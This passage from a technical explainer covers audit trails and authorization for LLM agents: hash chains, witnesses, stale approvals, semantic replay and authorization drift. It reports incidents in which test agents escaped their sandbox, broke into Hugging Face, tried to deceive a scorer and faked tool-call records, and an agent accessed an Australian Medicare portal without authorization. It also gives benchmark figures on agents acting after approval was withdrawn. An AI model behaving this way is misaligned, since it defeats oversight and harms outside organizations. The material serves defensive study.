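The "still to do" line helps catch missing calls, which a list of calls cannot reveal. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark in which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. If the session ends with no later record of a saved copy, a simple program can detect the omission.

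Even a complete record cannot show whether the linked sales records support the 8% figure, or what happened to the message after the mail server accepted it.

### How well the records worked

Shah and Kathrotia built the eight kinds of record into a small harness and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs each:

- injected text with a false claim about its source
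- a user constraint lost during compaction
- a memory that gained authority when the harness merged it with others
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data in the model's cache
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or received tainted data

They compared their records with OpenTelemetry spans and with a log that contained only tool calls. Recall is the share of faulty runs in which the checks found a violation.

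| Record | Recall | Harmless runs flagged | Exact cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans produced false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. The fixed checks missed only the cases where compaction lost a constraint by rewording it, because there was no missing identifier for the code to find. A model that compared the constraints with the shortened history caught most of these cases.

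Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the record to see which ones helped find the cause. The share of causes found fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs. It was 65.0% without the details of authority and saved states, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after rewriting. The large effect of the links fits DeFA's results, although DeFA has to infer most of its links afterwards, while a harness can record them as they arise.

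These scores are weak evidence of how the records would perform on ordinary failures, because Shah and Kathrotia inserted the kinds of fault that their format was designed to catch. Each fault shows up in a field that the format includes and the simpler logs lack. An agent that misreads a figure from a trusted record would pass every check in our example. The results for injected and natural failures in the table of attribution methods are a good reason to expect lower scores in practice, and Shah and Kathrotia call for tests on live systems.

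The time and storage needed are more certain, at least for the fixed checks. Over 20,000 transfers, writing a record and running these checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the code has to compare the text before and after. These delays are negligible next to a model call. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte, and a company with a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte daily.

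Storing full content takes more space. Agents that work through a screen need the most storage to audit, because the harness can't retrieve an old screenshot later and has to save the image. A thousand transfers with screenshots can take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Each check that uses a model also adds a model call. Shah and Kathrotia did not measure what these calls would cost or how many lost constraints the checks would catch in real use.

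## Keeping the record intact and using it after an incident

The company running an agent usually keeps the audit trail on its own computers. After an accident, that company may want to change the record, and so may an attacker who has broken into its systems. Ordinary software can't stop the owner of a computer from editing a file on it, so developers aim for *tamper evidence*, which means that anyone who checks the record can detect a change.

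### A chain of three records

Suppose the user approved version 2 of the summary, but the assistant sent version 3. Each of the log's three records includes the *hash* of the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The hashes below are invented and far shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User approves version 2 for Alice | none | a41f |
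| 2 | Assistant looks up Alice's address | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Assistant emails version 3 to Alice | 7c02 | e95b |

If rᵢ is the content of record i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. If someone changes the address in record 2, its hash will no longer be 7c02, but record 3 will still contain 7c02. A program that recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. It will also find one if someone removes record 2 or changes the order.

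The last record has no later record to expose a change. To hide the mistake, the operator can replace "version 3" with "version 2" in record 3 and compute a new hash, or delete the record. Changing record 1 takes only a little more work, because the operator can also recompute every later hash, and the rebuilt chain will pass the check.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and witnesses

A digital signature on each record prevents outsiders from rebuilding the chain, because they don't have the signing key. The operator usually has the key and can re-sign altered records. Signatures also don't reveal that the last record is missing, since the remaining signatures are still valid.

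A *Merkle tree* makes it possible to prove that one record belongs to a log without showing the others. A program hashes every record in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until it has a single hash, called the *root*. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that record 3 is in the batch, the operator gives an auditor the record, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes c from the record, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the root. A proof needs only 7 hashes for a batch of 100 records and 20 for a million. The root also depends on the last record, so it exposes the change that a simple chain misses, provided the operator can't replace the root too.

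Someone outside the operator's control therefore has to keep a copy of the root or the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this party as a *witness* that periodically stores the number of records and the last hash in the chain. In our example, a customer could store "3 records, e95b". The table assumes the witness did so before anyone changed the log.

| Change | Hash chain | Signed chain | Chain with a witness |
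|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits record 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An outsider edits record 3 and recomputes its hash | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The operator edits record 1 and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The operator shows two customers different chains | Missed | Missed | Detected |
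| The harness never records an email | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row is about *completeness* (nothing is missing from the log), while the methods above mainly protect *integrity* (nobody has altered the log). A witness can prove that a record has disappeared only if the record existed when the witness last stored the count. The hashes contain no trace of an action that never reached the log.

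### Three systems for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in a recorder for tool calls. It links the records in a hash chain, groups them into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the recorder computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Each value depends on the previous one, so the loss of a whole batch leaves a visible gap. The blockchain holds only hashes and a few details such as the time, and none of the agent's data.

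The tests involved tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the final event, as expected from the toy example. Adding Merkle trees extended detection to all ten. Only the published hashes revealed a *fork*, in which the operator keeps two valid histories and shows each to different people.

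Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch and signing the blockchain transaction took about 30 milliseconds, but a real system could do this in the background. The main choice is how often to publish the hashes. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves the newest records exposed for up to 100 seconds. With batches of that size, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of 10 would reduce the exposure to at most 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. These prices vary with exchange rates and network fees.

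Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may find it cheaper and simpler to use that service than a blockchain. A public blockchain is more useful when organizations have a dispute and had not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. The study did not test these alternatives against one another.

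It also examined how easily an investigator could find the relevant events in simulated failures. In one case, a text search of the plain log for a policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the correct event. This advantage comes from the fields, not the hashes, and a mature logging product would probably do better than the plain text search.

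*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) keeps its audit record in the same system that decides whether a tool call may run. The system scans the call's arguments for 22 known attack patterns, applies policy rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It signs each decision and adds it to a hash chain, so the log includes refused calls.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an ordinary "or" condition. The attacks came from documented techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new ones. Yuan and colleagues did not report an attempt to tamper with the audit trail. The design has no outside witness, so an operator who holds the signing keys could presumably rebuild the chain without detection.

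Brian Kuan's halo-record is much smaller, a Python package of about 5,300 lines that writes one chained record for each action. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, since a witness under the vendor's control would prove nothing to the vendor's customers.

All of these tools can miss an action that bypasses the code they monitor. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running that code in a protected part of the processor, which could prove to outsiders that the operator had not modified it, but they have not built this. After an attacker takes full control of the machine, new records may be false from the start, and the hashes will preserve them as written. Shah and Kathrotia add that neither Agent Flight Recorder nor AEGIS records what happens when the harness shortens the agent's history or merges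 its memories.

### Personal data and retention

An investigator has to read the summary to determine whether it revealed something confidential. But a log that contains every email, customer record and prompt is a tempting target for thieves, and the people described in it may have a legal right to have their data deleted. Deleting a record from a hash chain would make the chain fail its check.

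The usual solution is to keep the text in an archive and only its hash in the chain, as the earlier record of the email to Alice does with the summary. But an ordinary hash offers little protection for short values, because someone who obtained the log could hash every address in the company directory and see which one matched. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest storing identifiers as HMACs, the keyed hashes that macaroons also use. Without the secret key, nobody can test guesses against the log. The same address always gives the same result under the same key, so an investigator can still find all the emails to one person without seeing the address.

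An investigator can use a keyed hash to check a value they already have, but not to recover a lost one, so any text that someone may need to read still has to go in the archive. halo-record keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each value. It redacts by searching for common formats of secrets and personal data, so it could miss a sensitive remark in ordinary prose.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key. It derives a key Kₜ for batch t from a master secret, and derives the key for event i from Kₜ and the event's identifier. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But if a court orders the company to hand over Kₜ, the recipient can read the whole batch.

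Destroying a key makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Deleting only an event's own key is not enough, because the company could derive it again. The company has to destroy or replace the key material from which that key is derived, while preserving access to the other events it still needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Compliance depends partly on whether the remaining data, such as times and tool names, can still identify someone.

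Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components of certain regulated products. Our report-writing assistant would not normally be high-risk, but a similar agent that ranked CVs probably would be.

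These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission had proposed that they start no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore meet the logging requirement with records that a customer cannot independently check.

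### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At first, Hugging Face had extensive records of the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. In hours instead of the usual days, it reconstructed the sequence, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The safeguards on commercial models blocked requests containing the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

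Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. They retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so the count is incomplete. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

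An employee who worked on the timeline told Fortune (2026) that every destructive request to the cloud service included an argument that simulated the action without carrying it out. A log that recorded only the names of the operations, without their arguments, would have suggested attempts to destroy data.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had relevant evidence before the intrusion:

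| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual network activity by agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI takes the service offline and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
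| 19 July | A new alert reveals unusual account activity | OpenAI investigates, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. The link became clear only when the two companies compared their evidence and found that the credentials, the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server had all appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

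The earlier delays came mainly from how people interpreted the alerts and passed them on, so a hash chain would have done little to shorten them. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication. It also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a hindsight judgement, but it suggests that the useful evidence existed in time.

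Outside researchers later had access to records that Hugging Face lacked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the aim was to steal the test's solutions, but the transcripts suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

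Agent Flight Recorder deliberately omits reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. Omitting it in this case would have removed much of the evidence about motive. However, reasoning does not fully explain behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

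They found small-scale false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. Either way, a hash chain cannot correct a false entry that is already in the transcript when the harness computes its hash, so investigators need a second record, made where the command runs and beyond the agent's control.

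### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government heard about it 84 days later.

On 11 August, while reviewing earlier tests for unintended behaviour, OpenAI found that its AI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government medical statistics portal, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI's records had therefore preserved enough evidence to reveal the access, but nobody recognized it for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the incident.

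The company notified the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. It said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Services Australia informed the national cyber security centre five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the prime minister announced the breach on 23 September.

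The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, and Mynavi News reports that it also wrote to files on the system. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. This conclusion is more convincing than it would be from the absence of log entries alone, because the portal does not hold individual records. Australia's own systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

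## How permissions go wrong when the plan changes

An agent may change its plan several times between the user's approval and the action. A *stale approval* is one that remains in use after the facts or instructions it was based on have changed.

The report task can change in at least five ways, and each affects both the approval and the evidence available to a reviewer:

| Change | Example | What the earlier approval does not cover | What a reviewer may be unable to see |
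|---|---|---|---|
| A step fails | The mail server does not reply, so the assistant tries again | A second delivery | Whether the first email arrived |
| New facts arrive | Alice leaves the partner organization | Sending the report to someone outside the partnership | Which facts the user relied on |
| The user revises the request | The user wants customer names removed | The version that contains them | Which instruction applied when the assistant prepared the email |
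| The assistant delegates work | A second agent reviews the draft | That agent's access to the records behind it | What the second agent did, and the total across both agents |
| The harness summarizes older context | "Version 2 may go to Alice" becomes "the user approved the report" | Later versions and other recipients | The user's original words |

Many changes to a plan are harmless. If the assistant reads the approved records in a different order, nobody needs to approve anything again. But Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent may keep going after its parent has changed the plan, and that a cached result can remain available after the agent loses access to the source.

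### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose the harness checks the user's approval and queues the email, and the user then withdraws the approval. The text and address have not changed, so a program that compares their hashes still finds a match, and the email goes out. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in which an approval in Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code failed to control what ran. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as a command with arguments that the approval prompt did not show. Preventing those 12 failures requires tying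 the approval to the exact action, as SUDP does.

Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes *commit-time authorization*. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, the system must have at least one justification with all of these parts:

- a grant that is still active and names this exact effect
- current *premises*, which are the outside facts that the grant depends on
- completed dependencies, such as a finished review
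- a match between the request and the authorized effect
- a path of execution that nobody has cancelled

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves closing a support ticket at version 7. The customer then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager approves closing that version too, but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still active, and the second is for the current version. A program that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of the current version will find both and close the ticket, although no active approval covers version 8.

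The service that carries out the action has to make the final permission check in the same indivisible step as the change. This is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service can then issue a single-use reservation that expires after a time τ. If each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the reservation can take effect up to τ + 2ε after its issue, even if the user has withdrawn the approval in the meantime. A shorter τ reduces this delay, but more valid reservations expire unused.

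Computer-checked proofs support the design, assuming the policy lists every relevant fact and no action bypasses the check. Sometimes a relevant fact is unavailable. For a bank transfer, the system might be unable to tell whether someone has flagged the recipient's account since the approval. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a third verdict for such cases, *halt*, under which the system looks for the missing information before it decides. The proposal includes no measurements.

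### Whether agents notice the change

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would catch these changes themselves. Their instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. The approval or one of the conditions then changed during the task. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorized action when the service did not check authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
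|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for changes. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so those runs are weak evidence about its judgement. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that Anthropic's API refused.

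In a separate coding test, the same three stronger models published code to production in all 12 runs after the release owner had silently withdrawn approval. When the server checked the grant as part of publication, all 12 attempts failed. In 11 of them, the agent published instead to a staging server, which its instructions mentioned as a fallback and for which it had a separate grant.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. In three τ-bench tasks, the official scorer gave full credit for changes that agents had made after losing permission, because it checks only the final database.

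### One approval, two payments

A failed step can cause an agent to use one approval twice, even if every token works only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who confirms a single transfer of $500:

1. The issuer creates a single-use token, z₁, and the bank makes the transfer.
2. The bank's reply gets lost, so the agent does not know whether the transfer succeeded.
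3. The agent replans and requests the same transfer again.
4. The issuer knows that z₁ has been used, but has no record that the user's confirmation has been used too. It creates a new token, z₂.
5. The bank accepts z₂ and makes a second transfer.

Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*. Their system, CapLease, prevents it by counting uses of the authorization instead of uses of each token. It defines an authorization as

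α = (σ, e, b),

where σ is the action, including its arguments and target, e is the user's confirmation and b is the number of times the action may run. The issuer keeps a durable record for each pair of σ and e. At step 4, it would find the existing record and return it without adding to the allowance. Restarting the agent or giving the task to another one does not reset the count. If the user really wants a second transfer, it takes a new confirmation.

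Before the transfer, CapLease marks one use as "prepared" in an indivisible step, so two agents cannot claim it at once. It also creates a key that stays the same for every retry of that use. If the reply gets lost, the agent sends the request again with the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. This ensures that

payments made ≤ executions admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

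The first inequality holds only if the bank recognizes repeated keys. With a test service that did not, duplicate effects still occurred.

Agents often create the conditions for semantic replay by requesting an equivalent action again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. In 10,152 runs with three families of models, they did this in 39.8% of such cases. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart.

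Neither Progent nor SUDP prevented the issuer from authorizing the same action again in any of 282 test workflows, though SUDP stopped an agent from using the same grant twice. Under SUDP, the user normally signs each new operation, so the repeat authorizations were presumably possible because the test set-up let one confirmation produce several grants. A plain server-side ledger with the same records as CapLease worked as well as CapLease, which suggests that developers could add the count to an existing approval service without adopting a new kind of token.

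The issuer also has to recognize when two requests are for the same action. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%. Zhou and Zhang note that harder cases remain, since an agent that replans after a timeout may split the request into parts or switch to another tool. Two $250 transfers would not match an original $500 transfer, even though together they repeat the payment.

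### Two agents sharing one limit

Suppose the user allows the assistant to buy one market dataset for the report. The assistant asks agents A and B to find it and lets each buy one. If n_A and n_B are the numbers they buy, each agent's limit is

n_A ≤ 1 and n_B ≤ 1,

but the user's limit was

n_A + n_B ≤ 1.

Both agents can obey their own limits and still buy two datasets between them. Narrowing each agent's token does not prevent this, because a service that checks the tokens separately does not count the agents' combined purchases.

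Zhou and Zhang describe a solution in which the agents share a record of the remaining allowance. Agent A reserves the one permitted purchase before it contacts the seller, so B finds nothing left. The system must check the allowance and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could see "one left" at the same moment. CapLease applies the same idea to delegation by deducting a delegate's allowance from its parent's.

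If A's purchase times out, the harness cannot tell whether it went through. Releasing A's reservation could let B buy a second dataset, while holding it indefinitely could leave the assistant with none. Withdrawing the grant prevents A from trying again but does not reveal whether the first attempt worked, so the harness has to keep the reservation until the seller confirms what happened.

### Authorization drift

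*Authorization drift* is a series of individually reasonable steps that together go beyond what the user authorized. It can happen without an attacker or a failed step. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. To improve the draft, it looks through private customer history and then searches a manager's mailbox.

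Their benchmark contains 648 tasks and distinguishes four kinds of drift:

- *Data drift* is access to information outside the permitted data.
- *Tool drift* is the use of tools beyond those permitted.
- *Scope drift* is work on goals that the user did not set.
- *Time drift* is continuing or replanning after the task should have ended.

Each task in Cao and colleagues' study has a permitted way to finish and a more tempting shortcut that breaks the limits. Tool results include details that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, but they don't include an instruction to take it. The researchers count a run as drifting if it includes any of the forbidden calls they listed in advance.

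| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
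| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. The drift was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models finished without drifting. Low drift can mean that an agent does very little, as with Llama-4-Maverick. Giving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a separate planner and executor reduced its drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

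Data drift was the most common kind for almost every model and tended to occur in the first half of a run, while the other three came later. Limiting early searches might therefore help with data drift, and checking whether the task is already complete could catch some of the rest.

These percentages do not show how often agents drift in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. A human reviewer also found the permitted path feasible in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks. The study tested no models from OpenAI or Google, and none of Anthropic's most recent ones.

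### Checking each step against earlier ones

A program that examines calls one at a time can miss drift from the user's request, because the agent may have permission to use every tool involved. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with access to a user's calendar, email and messages. The user asks it only to find free meeting times. It reads the calendar, searches email for context, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. The ordinary access rules allow all of these calls.

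Their checker, RAC, makes each step inherit its authority from an earlier one:

1. The session starts with a grant, here to read Alice's calendar and find free times.
2. For each new call, RAC uses the harness's records to find the accepted step that produced the call's inputs. It ignores the model's own account of where they came from.
3. It compares the call with the actions, resources, purposes and conditions that the earlier step passed on.
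4. If the call fits, RAC allows it and works out what later steps may inherit. This can stay the same or shrink.
5. If the call does not fit, RAC blocks it, and no later step can build on it.

If B is the inherited set of resources and C is the set that the new step may pass on, the next step inherits B ∩ C. Reading the calendar passes on nothing that would justify an email search, so RAC stops the assistant before it searches.

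Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 300 workflows written by an LLM planner that had no information about the checker. Recall here counts only the forbidden steps that a method reached:

| Method | Forbidden steps blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 80 of 237 | 0.338 |
| History of accessed resources | 163 of 243 | 0.671 |
| Allowed tools and history | 163 of 237 | 0.688 |
| RAC | 207 of 223 | 0.928 |

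The history-based check could detect a new resource, but not the use of a familiar resource for a new purpose. No method blocked a permitted step. However, the test included only decisions whose answer was clear from the tool calls themselves, and a checker would probably make more mistakes on the ambiguous ones.

RAC also assumes that the original grant is correct. The prototype lets each call take its authority from only one earlier step, so it can reject a summary that combines two separately authorized records. This limit would affect our report-writing assistant almost immediately.

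### Rules lost in summaries

When the harness summarizes a long history, the agent may lose a rule it had been following. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the next message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

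Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. It comes from a broader test by Wang and colleagues, who inserted user constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

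Keeping the constraints separate from the summary worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages, listed the constraints and added the list to each summary. This preserved 90–95% of the constraints, and the agent then made the compliant choice in 93–96% of test questions. Shah and Kathrotia recommend building the list before any untrusted text enters the context, so that injected instructions cannot alter it.

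More recent results suggest that 17% is too pessimistic for strong models in real use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 constraints from real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the first summary that followed them. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a build requirement by rereading its files, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

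Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7, even though both models were prompted to include constraints to keep. The omissions do not explain the cheating, which started before the first summary.

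A rule that the harness enforces in code, such as "send only to Alice", still works after it disappears from the prompt.

### Why asking again is not enough

Agents change their plans so often that requesting a new approval for each change would produce many requests, and approval fatigue would make each answer less reliable. Most of the requests would also be unnecessary, because the new plan often stays within the original grant.

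Asking the user again can even cause the mistake it is meant to prevent. Suppose the $500 transfer succeeded but the reply got lost. If the agent asks whether to send $500, the user may say yes, thinking the first attempt failed. CapLease would treat this as a new confirmation and allow a second payment. Before asking the user, the harness should check with the bank what happened to the original transfer.

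The harness can also ask only about changes it detects. It may not learn that someone has changed a condition in another company's system, and if the agent's summary has lost a rule, the agent has no reason to ask about it. With drift, each request may look reasonable on its own, so the user needs to see the original grant and the earlier steps as well as the next call. The user can also withdraw the new approval after the harness checks it but before the action takes effect, so asking again doesn't close the gap between checking and acting.

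Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold and asking only when the agent needs more authority or the grant is unclear. They also suggest authorizing limited exploration first, so that the agent can look for a plan within the existing grant before it requests a wider one. This requires the harness to record the conditions each approval depends on, which a log entry that says only "approved" does not include.

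## Describing tasks, authority and history as entities and relations

An approval depends on things such as one version of a summary, the records it was based on, and one address. If the harness stores these dependencies as links between named things, a program can work out which approvals a change affects. Databases, access-control systems and scientific workflows used such links long before LLM agents, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

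### Entities, relationships and triples

Chen (1976), in *The Entity-Relationship Model*, describes data as entities and the relationships among them. An *entity* is anything that we can identify separately, such as a person or a document. Entities of the same type form a set, and a *relationship* associates members of such sets. A relationship among n sets is therefore a set of combinations,

R ⊆ E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ,

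in which each combination has one member from each set. "Approved" might relate users, document versions and recipients, and one of its members could be (user-117, version 2, Alice). Entities and relationships can both have attributes, such as the date of an approval. The types also help to catch mistakes, since a program can reject an entry in which a document approves a user.

A *typed triple*, the smallest piece of such a description, consists of two things and the named relation between them, as in `summary-2 wasDerivedFrom record-11`. Triples that have things in common form a graph.

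A triple connects only two things, so splitting a fact about three things into triples can lose information. Suppose the user approved version 1 for Bob and version 2 for Alice. Four triples could record that the user approved version 1, version 2, Alice and Bob, but they would not record which version was for whom, and a program might conclude that version 2 can go to Bob. The usual solution is to make each approval an entity with its own name and link it to its version and its recipient.

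### Permission as a path

Google's authorization system, which Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe, stores permissions as relations between objects and users. It serves Drive, Calendar, YouTube and many other products. In slightly simplified notation, three entries could give our user access to a record:

```
record:11#parent@folder:approved
folder:approved#viewer@group:sales#member
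group:sales#member@user-117
```

The first entry places record 11 in the folder of approved records. The second lets every member of the sales group view the folder, and the third makes the user a member. The application also needs a general rule that a record inherits the viewers of its folder. Zanzibar checks whether the user may view the record by following the path from the record to the folder, the group and the user. Rules can combine sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion.

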